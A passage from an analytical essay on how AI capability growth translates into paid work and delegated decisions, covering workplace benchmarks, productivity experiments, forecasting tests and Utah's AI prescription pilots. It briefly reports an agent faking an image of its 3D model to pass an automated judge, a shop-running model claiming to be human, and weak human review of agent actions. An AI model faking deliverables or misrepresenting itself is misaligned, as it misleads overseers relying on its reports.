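Success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so the length of task a model can do is a misleading measure of progress. The leading models' odds of giving a usable answer grew by about half each year, which raised their success rates by 8 to 10 percentage points. A year's growth was enough for them to achieve the same success rate on tasks more than 20 times as long. The length of task at a given success rate therefore doubled every 2.7 months, which looks even faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. If success rates had fallen as steeply with task length as METR's do, the same growth in the odds would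 have taken more than nine months to double the length. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

### Larger models and newer models

The 41 models differ in both size and age, so Mertens and colleagues could estimate the effect of each separately. The table applies their estimates to a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters that came out before 2025. It shows how many percentage points the success rate would gain if the model were larger, or if it were newer.

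| Change to the model | 10-minute task | 100-minute task | 1,000-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion parameters | 8.8 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Released in 2025 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.2 |

Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks, while newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. The slight rise along the second row is not statistically significant. A developer who used extra compute only to add parameters would therefore gain least on tasks that take a worker a day or a week.

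This weakens the simplest argument from compute, that a bigger model is better at everything. Compute may still matter for long tasks, because size is only one use for it. Developers usually trained the newer models on more text and with more reinforcement learning, both of which take compute. Mertens and colleagues suggest that a model may need extra training to combine short steps into a long piece of work. They compared models by size and release date, so they can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

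### What a self-contained assignment leaves out

The assignments were easier than real work in one important way, because each came with all the information the model needed. In an office, finding that information is often most of the problem. Before replying to a complaint, for example, someone has to work out which order the customer means, whether a colleague has already promised a refund, and which version of the returns policy applied at the time.

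The models also could not open files, use software or ask anyone a question, and their answers had to stay under 700 words. That limit seems to have rarely mattered, since 84% of the answers were shorter than 600 words. But if a task takes a person two days, a page and a half of text is probably only part of what an employer wants.

The results also measure capability, not adoption. To use a model, a firm has to connect it to company records, satisfy regulators and pay for both, and Mertens and colleagues did not count those costs. On the other hand, the newest models in the study came out in August 2025, so the success rates are well out of date.

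### Professionals working with AI

An experiment on people using AI can relate compute to work more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, following a similar experiment with translators in 2024. The experiment randomly assigned each person to work with one of 13 language models or with none. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included evaluating vendor contracts, analyzing a statistical test and correcting a junior analyst's report. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals rated it at least 5 out of 7.

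Among the people who used AI, a tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with 6.3% less time per task. If that relation held for a thousandfold increase, tasks would take about 82% as long (0.937³), so a 26-minute task would still take more than 21 minutes. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years.

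Even this modest effect could be due to chance. Merali's standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so a tenfold increase in compute could cut the time by 16% or lengthen it by 6%. For a thousandfold increase, the range is from 41% less time to 18% more.

Merali also estimated that each year of AI progress cut task time by about 8%. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which at his estimated rate would save 4.8% of the time each year. He attributed 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the remaining 44% to better methods.

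Merali's split is unreliable because its two estimates come from different groups. For the yearly trend, he counted people without AI as though they had used a model from November 2022, so the trend partly reflects the effect of having AI at all. The compute estimate covers only people who had AI. The split is close to the earlier rough estimate of 59% for compute, but the uncertainty is so large that this agreement is only weak evidence for the split.

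In the experiment, people with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without it, but their average time fell by only 143 seconds, from about 27 minutes, and that difference was not statistically significant. Average pay per minute gives great weight to people who finish very fast. For example, if two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, and AI then lets one finish in 5 minutes while the other still takes 30, their average time falls by 42% but their average pay per minute rises by 250%.

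### Better models without better results

Merali also had professionals grade the models' unaided work on the analytical tasks. A tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by about half a point. The best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working alone.

People who worked with AI averaged a grade of about 4.3, however good their model was. They improved the drafts of weak models, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. Merali thinks they pulled the results back toward their own standard. Some may also have asked the model for help with only part of the task, and so never seen the answer that earned the high grade.

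This result is an exception to the fourth premise. More compute made the models better at the tasks, but the finished work didn't improve because the people working from the models' output didn't preserve the gains. An employer could get more from a better model by training staff to recognize when its draft is better than their own. The employer could also let the model do the whole task, but people would then have less chance to catch its mistakes.

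### Analytical work and work with tools

In Merali's experiment, AI helped much more with analytical tasks than with agentic ones. Analytical tasks consisted of analysis and writing, such as interpreting a set of results. Agentic tasks needed several actions with outside tools, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.34 on agentic tasks, though the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

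The gap between analytical and agentic tasks seemed to widen with newer models. Each year of progress cut the time by 10.7% on analytical tasks and by 4.8% on agentic tasks, though the agentic figure was again too uncertain to exclude zero. The gap did not widen in the same way with compute alone. A tenfold increase in compute saved about 5% of the time on analytical tasks and 7% on agentic tasks, and neither figure was statistically significant.

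The participants worked in a chat window, and their models had little access to tools. A model could explain how to build the schedule, but the participant had to build it. The result is therefore good evidence that advice helps less when most of the work is clicking and typing, but it is not a good guide to how agents that can operate the software would perform.

### Documents that experts prefer

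OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task requires a finished piece of work that a professional would deliver, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert compares two unlabeled versions, one by a model and one by a human professional, and decides which is better or calls a tie. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time.

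That is strong evidence that AI can do more than answer exam questions. But a model that wins most comparisons can't necessarily replace the professional, because the comparisons don't measure how much harm its losing documents would do. If a model writes nine contracts that are slightly better than a lawyer's and one that leaves out the payment terms, it wins 90% of the comparisons, but the client may still prefer the lawyer.

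### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and span 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

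When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of them. Less than eight months later, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With a sample of this size, the true rate for Claude Fable 5 could easily be 5 points higher or lower, but chance can't explain the whole increase.

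Some of the increase came from a better setup for the agents rather than from training. For the latest results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful chip for jobs such as rendering. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models, because its tokens cost more. The index therefore measures what a model can do with good tools and a generous amount of inference compute.

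At these prices, the agents were not yet clearly cheaper than freelancers. If Claude Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, because it succeeded on only 15.8% of them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects were worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average. The true cost per success was lower, since many attempts stayed under the limit, and prices are falling quickly. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the 16% of projects that were good enough.

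AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and compared both versions of a project, and adjusted it to agree with the human judges on older models. But it was much too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. The actual model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the same software skills that the agents lack.

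Success on these projects did not fall as the human working time increased, and if anything rose slightly. This supports the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found, and it can't be an effect of short answers, because the agents had to deliver complete projects. The agents couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Outside programming, how long a task takes a person seems to be a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

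The best score is 74% on GDPval but 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, although both compare AI's work with a professional's. The most likely reason is that the kinds of work differ. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents, which language models do easily, whereas many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and judge how the result looks or sounds.

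Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and a third in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want when the brief is vague, and respond when they change their minds.

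### Models as colleagues at a research group

Epoch AI tested work with more of this surrounding context by giving models its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged their work by the standards it would apply to a person. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average.

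*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though the two newer versions had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The two results are compatible because work can earn most of its points and still be unusable. An article with a good structure, clear charts and one invented figure might get 80% from a grader, but an editor would have to check every number before publishing it. Scores can therefore rise for some time before people have much less left to do. Eleven tasks at one small organization are a narrow sample, but the people grading them knew exactly what they needed.

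### Code that a project would accept

Software offers another way to compare partial success with usable work. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to test whether the people who maintain a program would accept an AI-written change into it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria. A change must fix the problem, break nothing else, and follow the project's conventions.

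In October 2026 Cognition released a second version, FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison. FrontierCode also measures whether a model keeps a change small and makes it easy for the next programmer to understand, which ordinary tests don't reward. This brings it closer to the standard that matters to an employer.

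### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that employees gave them, but did much better on some kinds of work than on others. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown by specific task with a breakdown by broad category from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Work | Completed without help |
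|---|---|
| *Specific tasks* | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |
| *Broad categories* | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |

Monitoring a training run is the closest of these to a routine task, because an engineer could list most of the warning signs. Code that serves models has to run fast and fit into a large existing system, so it can go wrong in many more ways. The lower success rate for infrastructure than for analysis also resembles the gap in Merali's experiment, although here the agents could use tools. The comparison is rough because task lengths may differ between categories.

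An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to an expert. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. These answers are hypothetical and come from employees of a company that sells such agents, but the researchers also use the agents heavily. In October the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

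OpenAI's researchers can tolerate a high failure rate from agents because they have the skill to recognize bad work. Some complained that agents lack judgment about which research is worth doing and produce low-quality output that people must review closely before an experiment is scaled up. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished tasks can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct.

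People also supplied most of the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

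## Whether AI can take over routine decisions

The fifth premise is that AI's growing capability extends to decisions, and that people are willing to hand those decisions over. One part can be true without the other. A hospital may refuse to let a program prescribe even if it chooses drugs well, and a shopper may let an error-prone program spend their money. The forecasts mostly cover routine decisions, meaning frequent choices within set limits.

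### Forecasting as a test of judgment

Many decisions depend on a forecast, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Forecasts are easier to grade than most judgments because the outcome eventually becomes known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. It compares the models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

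A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports results from ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, on which lower scores are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117, and the best model a year later scored 0.102. The superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, or about another year of progress at that pace. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters was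 no longer statistically significant. The best system came from Cassi AI. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives overall scores on a scale where 100 is perfect and an uninformed guess gets 50. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first with 69.3, and Lightning Rod's own model came fourth with 67.7.

More capable models tend to forecast better. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy on ForecastBench and the Epoch Capabilities Index across 23 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. On the paper's own test, which uses simulated worlds, the correlation was 0.63 across 31 models. These results support the argument from compute only indirectly, because better methods also raise the index. Cassi's system instead uses more compute at inference. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent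 information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them, which takes far more compute than a single answer.

The comparison with people is weaker than the July announcement suggests. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute agrees that its own estimate becomes less reliable with time.

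The type of question matters too. About half of the dispute concerns questions that ForecastBench generates from statistical series, such as share prices, where a model can look up a long history. The other questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored about 0.039 on the market questions in April 2026 and the best AI 0.059. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions as well.

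But ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which combines the judgments of everyone who has placed a bet, so a system can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much combining a model's forecast with the price improves on the price alone. Over 25 rounds of questions, the improvement stayed near zero and did not grow with model scale, while superforecasters added at least some information in the one round with published human forecasts.

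This seriously limits what we can infer from the scores about decisions, because a manager choosing between two suppliers has no market price to copy. The results on statistical questions are better evidence of independent skill, and they suggest that AI will do best at decisions with long records and quick feedback, such as how much stock to order.

### Running a shop

Running a shop combines many such decisions with bargaining and customer service. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

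Anthropic published results from a second phase that December. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, more powerful models and new tools had made the shop profitable, but customers could still manipulate the AI, and it ran into legal problems. The improvement supports the first part of the premise, though we can't tell from one shop how much came from the models and how much from the tools.

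The remaining weakness matters more in an ordinary shop than in an office where the customers are colleagues having fun. One absurd discount can wipe out the profit from 99 good sales, and customers who learn how to get it will come back for more. Tests that average over ordinary cases, such as the management assignments on which Mertens and colleagues found 56% of answers usable, don't measure how a model performs when people try to exploit it.

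### Why decisions are harder to train for than proofs

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to lending decisions than to formal proofs because the outcome of a loan takes much longer to appear. A program can check a proof as soon as a model has written it, so thousands of proofs a day can provide rewards for training. A loan may take five years to go bad, and by then the developer has replaced the model and the economy has changed.

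A reward based on the result of a single loan would also mostly reflect luck. A good loan can fail because the borrower falls ill, and a reckless one can be repaid. If one way of choosing borrowers led to defaults on 5% of loans and a better way led to defaults on 4%, a lender would have to make about 6,700 loans under each method and wait for the outcomes. Even then, it would have only an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

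A model may not receive all the facts that determine the right decision, and more reasoning can't make up for the missing ones. In Utah, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Some of the drugs on its list are safe only with regular blood tests, but researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to patients' test results. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their objection that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

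Finally, nobody observes what would have happened after the opposite decision. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so its records don't show which good customers it turned away. It could find out by approving a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but a doctor can't prescribe a drug that seems dangerous to learn its effects. Forecasting avoids this problem because an election has the same result whatever the forecaster predicted.

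Developers can instead train and test a model on what experts decided. This gives quick feedback, but it rewards the model for agreeing with experts even when they are wrong. If two doctors agree on 95% of cases, a model that agrees with each of them 95% of the time may be as good as they are, or better, or it may make rarer but worse mistakes. Developers can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

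### When handing over a decision pays

Whether a given level of accuracy is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong and a human reviewer would correct a share *c* of those errors. If an error costs *h* and a review costs *r*, it makes sense to drop the review when

*e* × *c* × *h* < *r*

The left side is the expected cost of the AI errors that a reviewer would have corrected. The table applies the rule to two decisions that the AI makes with the same accuracy. All the figures are invented.

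| | Refund request | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors a reviewer corrects | 60% | 60% |
| Cost of an error | $20 | $20,000 |
| Cost of a review | $1.50 | $50 |
| Expected cost of the extra errors, per decision | $0.60 | $600 |
| Cheaper choice | Drop the review | Keep the review |
| Error rate at which the costs are equal | 12.5% | 0.42% |

A shop can let a model decide refunds if it is right 88% of the time, but a clinic should keep reviewing a model's diagnoses until it is right 99.6% of the time. Researchers have hardly been able to measure reliability that high on long tasks. As models improve, more decisions can be left to them without review, beginning with those where errors do little harm compared with the effort of checking.

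The quality of human review matters as much as the quality of the AI. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of the actions it asks permission for. Many barely look at what they are approving. The programmer Simon Willison reports that in a controlled study of 1,053 paid developers, human reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89%.

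Suppose the diagnostic model's error rate falls to 1%. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors saves an expected $120 per case, more than the $50 the review costs. A reviewer who corrects only 13.6% saves about $27, so the clinic loses money on the review. Under the rule, the clinic would then hand over the decision, but only because the checking is poor. Better checking might be safer than handing it over and still save more than it costs.

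People can also review only the cases the model is likely to get wrong, provided the model can recognize them. If it can pick out the 10% of cases that contain 80% of its errors, reviewing only those costs an average of $5 per decision and saves $96. The net saving is $91, compared with $70 for reviewing every case.

The rule can lead to a different decision if the party that pays for the review doesn't pay for all the harm from mistakes. Suppose a company expects to pay only a tenth of the harm from a wrong diagnosis. With an error rate of 1% and the 60% reviewer, a $50 review saves the company only $12, so it would drop the review even though its patients would lose $120 per case. Liability law therefore affects which decisions companies hand over to AI, as well as who gets compensation.

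### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone unusually far in letting AI make medical decisions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can agree to waive specific state rules for a single service from one company, for up to a year at a time. The state waived its requirements for Doctronic, and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

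Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to pay Doctronic $4 to have its AI renew a clinician's prescription after they answer some questions. The service covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure and asthma, and the AI can't change the dose or start a new drug. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterward. Later renewals involve a clinician only when the system's rules require it.

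A newer pilot, by the company Nolla Health, lets AI write first prescriptions. It began on October 5, 2026, and covers only mild to moderate acne in adults. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe how it works:

1. The patient scans their face with an app and fills in a medical history.
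2. The software scores the acne and either chooses from eight creams and gels or refers the patient to a doctor. It must refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne, for example.
3. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
4. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription itself, and a physician reviews it afterward in a weekly check.
5. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

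To move to a later stage, Nolla's AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a required referral. If something goes seriously wrong, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians approve every prescription. A licensed physician's name appears on each prescription at every stage.

The design follows the same logic as the delegation rule. State officials write that they are less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would cause greater and less reversible harm. The likely side effects of acne creams are redness and peeling, so even a fairly high error rate would do limited damage. The state set a stricter standard for a pilot renewing psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the AI must agree with clinicians in more than 98%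 of the first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000.

There are still too few cases to rule out rare harm. If physicians find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. That upper limit falls to 0.6% after 500 cases without a serious error, and to 0.24% after 1,250. These limits are reassuring for a face cream but not for a heart drug, where one fatal mistake in every thousand renewals would be unacceptable and might not show up in the first 1,250 cases.

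Doctronic's results so far are mixed. Before the pilot, the company reported that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases (Deseret News, 2026), but that figure did not come from a controlled study. Doctronic now claims 97% agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other and that the system tends to be too cautious. But in 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The state is having ten volunteer clinicians check the data.

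The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that patients made between January and September. If only those count toward the threshold of 250 per group, at most two groups of medicines can have moved past the first stage in nine months. An AI that hands over three-quarters of its cases may be safe, but it doesn't save clinicians much work. In an early report, state officials wrote that they did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

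A fair assessment would compare the AI with usual practice, which is often less careful than patients imagine. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewals with little individual review of recent tests or changes in a patient's health. But a renewal can also prompt a visit. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. Comparing the AI's decision with a doctor's on the same form doesn't account for the loss of that visit.

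Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear. The JAMA Internal Medicine paper found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required patients to use private arbitration. The state says patients keep all their legal remedies, companies may not broadly disclaim liability, and each company must have insurance or money set aside for harm caused by its AI. Its slides also mention changes to the terms to clarify liability. Whether patients can collect compensation will remain uncertain until one files a claim.

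### How much autonomy users give agents

Outside regulated work, users decide how much to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, which by default needs a person to approve each action. New users let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

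Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. The comparison doesn't prove that experience creates trust, since people who distrust the agent may quit before their 750th session.

The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic therefore thinks that habit and trust were partly responsible, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. This supports treating the two parts of the premise separately.

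Anthropic also used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo a mistake. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because they don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

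These data come from one company and end in early 2026. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that the estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months, which suggests people were handing over more important work.

Consumers have begun to delegate purchases as well. In a survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 16% of people said that in the previous six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. About 10% had used an agent to buy something, and 11% had let AI handle their finances or banking tasks. The survey covered more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, according to CXM's *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds*. Some respondents may have counted older automatic services, such as scheduled savings transfers, so these figures probably overstate how many people use AI agents.

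Shopping is a natural place to start under the delegation rule. The wrong brand of dish soap costs a few dollars, the buyer can often return it, and checking every choice would take much of the time the agent is meant to save. A mortgage is also a purchase, but a small error in the interest rate could cost far more.

### Whether institutions or competition will set the pace

Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, and fellow Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect people to hand over important decisions slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of useful products, and argue that people, organizations and laws limit how fast products spread. They give the example of electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect people to be most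 cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

Doctors' reaction to the pilots fits this view. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter protesting the Doctronic pilot, which they had not helped to approve. The state refused to suspend it but later removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before starting its own pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. About 40 states have passed laws on how clinicians may use AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The firm also notes that Medicare usually pays for a clinician's work on each visit, which poorly suits software that costs a lot to build but almost nothing for each additional use.

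The counterargument is that competition and falling prices push people to delegate decisions to AI anyway. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, cited a shortage of workers, long waits and high prices in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The state's slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots.

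Cheaper AI increases the pressure to drop human review, even if the AI is no more accurate. Suppose a decision costs $75 for AI and $25 for human review. Dropping the review saves 25%. If the AI's price falls to $1, dropping the review saves 96%, although the expected harm from each unreviewed decision is the same. A company that keeps the review will then struggle to compete with one that doesn't.

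Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Competition should quickly lead companies and customers to let AI handle refunds, household shopping and software changes, where whoever saves money also bears most of the harm from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for diagnoses and court rulings, because the people at risk from mistakes are not the ones who would save money by cutting reviews.

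Utah shows that institutions can also speed up delegation to AI. One state office and one regulator were enough to set aside a licensing rule there, despite objections from most of the medical board. Insurance may be a more lasting check than those objections. If an insurer charges more to cover a system that makes costly mistakes, the insured company has a reason to keep paying for reviews even when its competitors have cheaper software.

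## Forecasts made from these trends

In October 2024 the consultancy Gartner predicted that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Software companies have quoted the figure widely, but Gartner does not explain in its public announcements how it reached the number or what counts as a decision. Gartner repeated the forecast in June 2025 and also cited a poll of webinar attendees, but that poll was about their organizations' investment in agents. In the same announcement, it predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

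Nobody counts work decisions, so it will be hard to say in 2028 whether Gartner was right. Suppose a company's 1,000 employees each make 50 decisions a day, and the company installs an agent that makes 10,000 small restocking decisions a day. The agent then makes 17% of the company's decisions, even if employees still make every decision they made before.

### From a trend to a date

To make a forecast that others can check, a forecaster chooses a measure of AI's ability, fits a curve to its past values, and extends the curve until it reaches a threshold. The predicted date depends on the choice of measure, curve, and threshold.

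The MIT study of workplace assignments shows how much a forecast depends on the curve used to extend the trend. The leading models' success rate reached about 70% in the third quarter of 2025 and was rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. A straight line would pass 100% around the end of 2028, which is impossible. Mertens and colleagues also describe the progress as a failure rate that halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so success never reaches 100%. Starting from 30% failure, that gives about 91% success at the start of 2030. Their own forecast for 2030 is 88% to 97%, depending on task length.

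METR models its time horizons with an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. It also tried a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date) on AI models released up to March 2025, but both fitted much worse. It decided against an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. We therefore can't predict from past growth whether or when the trend will level off.

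An exponential curve and a faster one give similar dates for reaching a nearby threshold. Suppose a 12-hour horizon takes four months to double. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon reaches a month of work after about 15 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches that length after about 13 months. But these shrinking doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, so the faster curve predicts an infinite horizon at that point.

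The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios for AI through 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considers all of them plausible. A rough calculation shows how much such scenarios differ. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a time horizon of about a working week. If progress stalled, the horizon at the end of 2030 would still be a week. It would be about three months if it doubled every 14 months, three years if it doubled every seven, and more than a century of one person's work if it doubled every four.

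The acceptable error rate can affect a forecast even more than how fast errors fall. In the earlier example of delegated decisions, a shop could stop reviewing refunds once the AI's error rate fell to 12.5%, while a clinic had to keep reviewing diagnoses until the rate fell to 0.42%. If errors in both cases start at 30% in 2025 and halve every two and a half years, the shop reaches its threshold in late 2028 and the clinic in about 2041. The clinic's date is only an illustration, since the MIT study did not test diagnosis at that level of accuracy.

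### When AI could do a month of work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR extrapolates the trend to estimate when a model will complete half of month-long software tasks, counting a month as about 167 working hours. METR chose a month partly because new employees begin to produce value for a company after roughly that long. The trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 pointed to about 2027, but METR had little confidence in it because it rested on only seven models. The intervals left out most of METR's uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

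We can repeat the calculation from a later starting point. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The number of doublings from there to a month is

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

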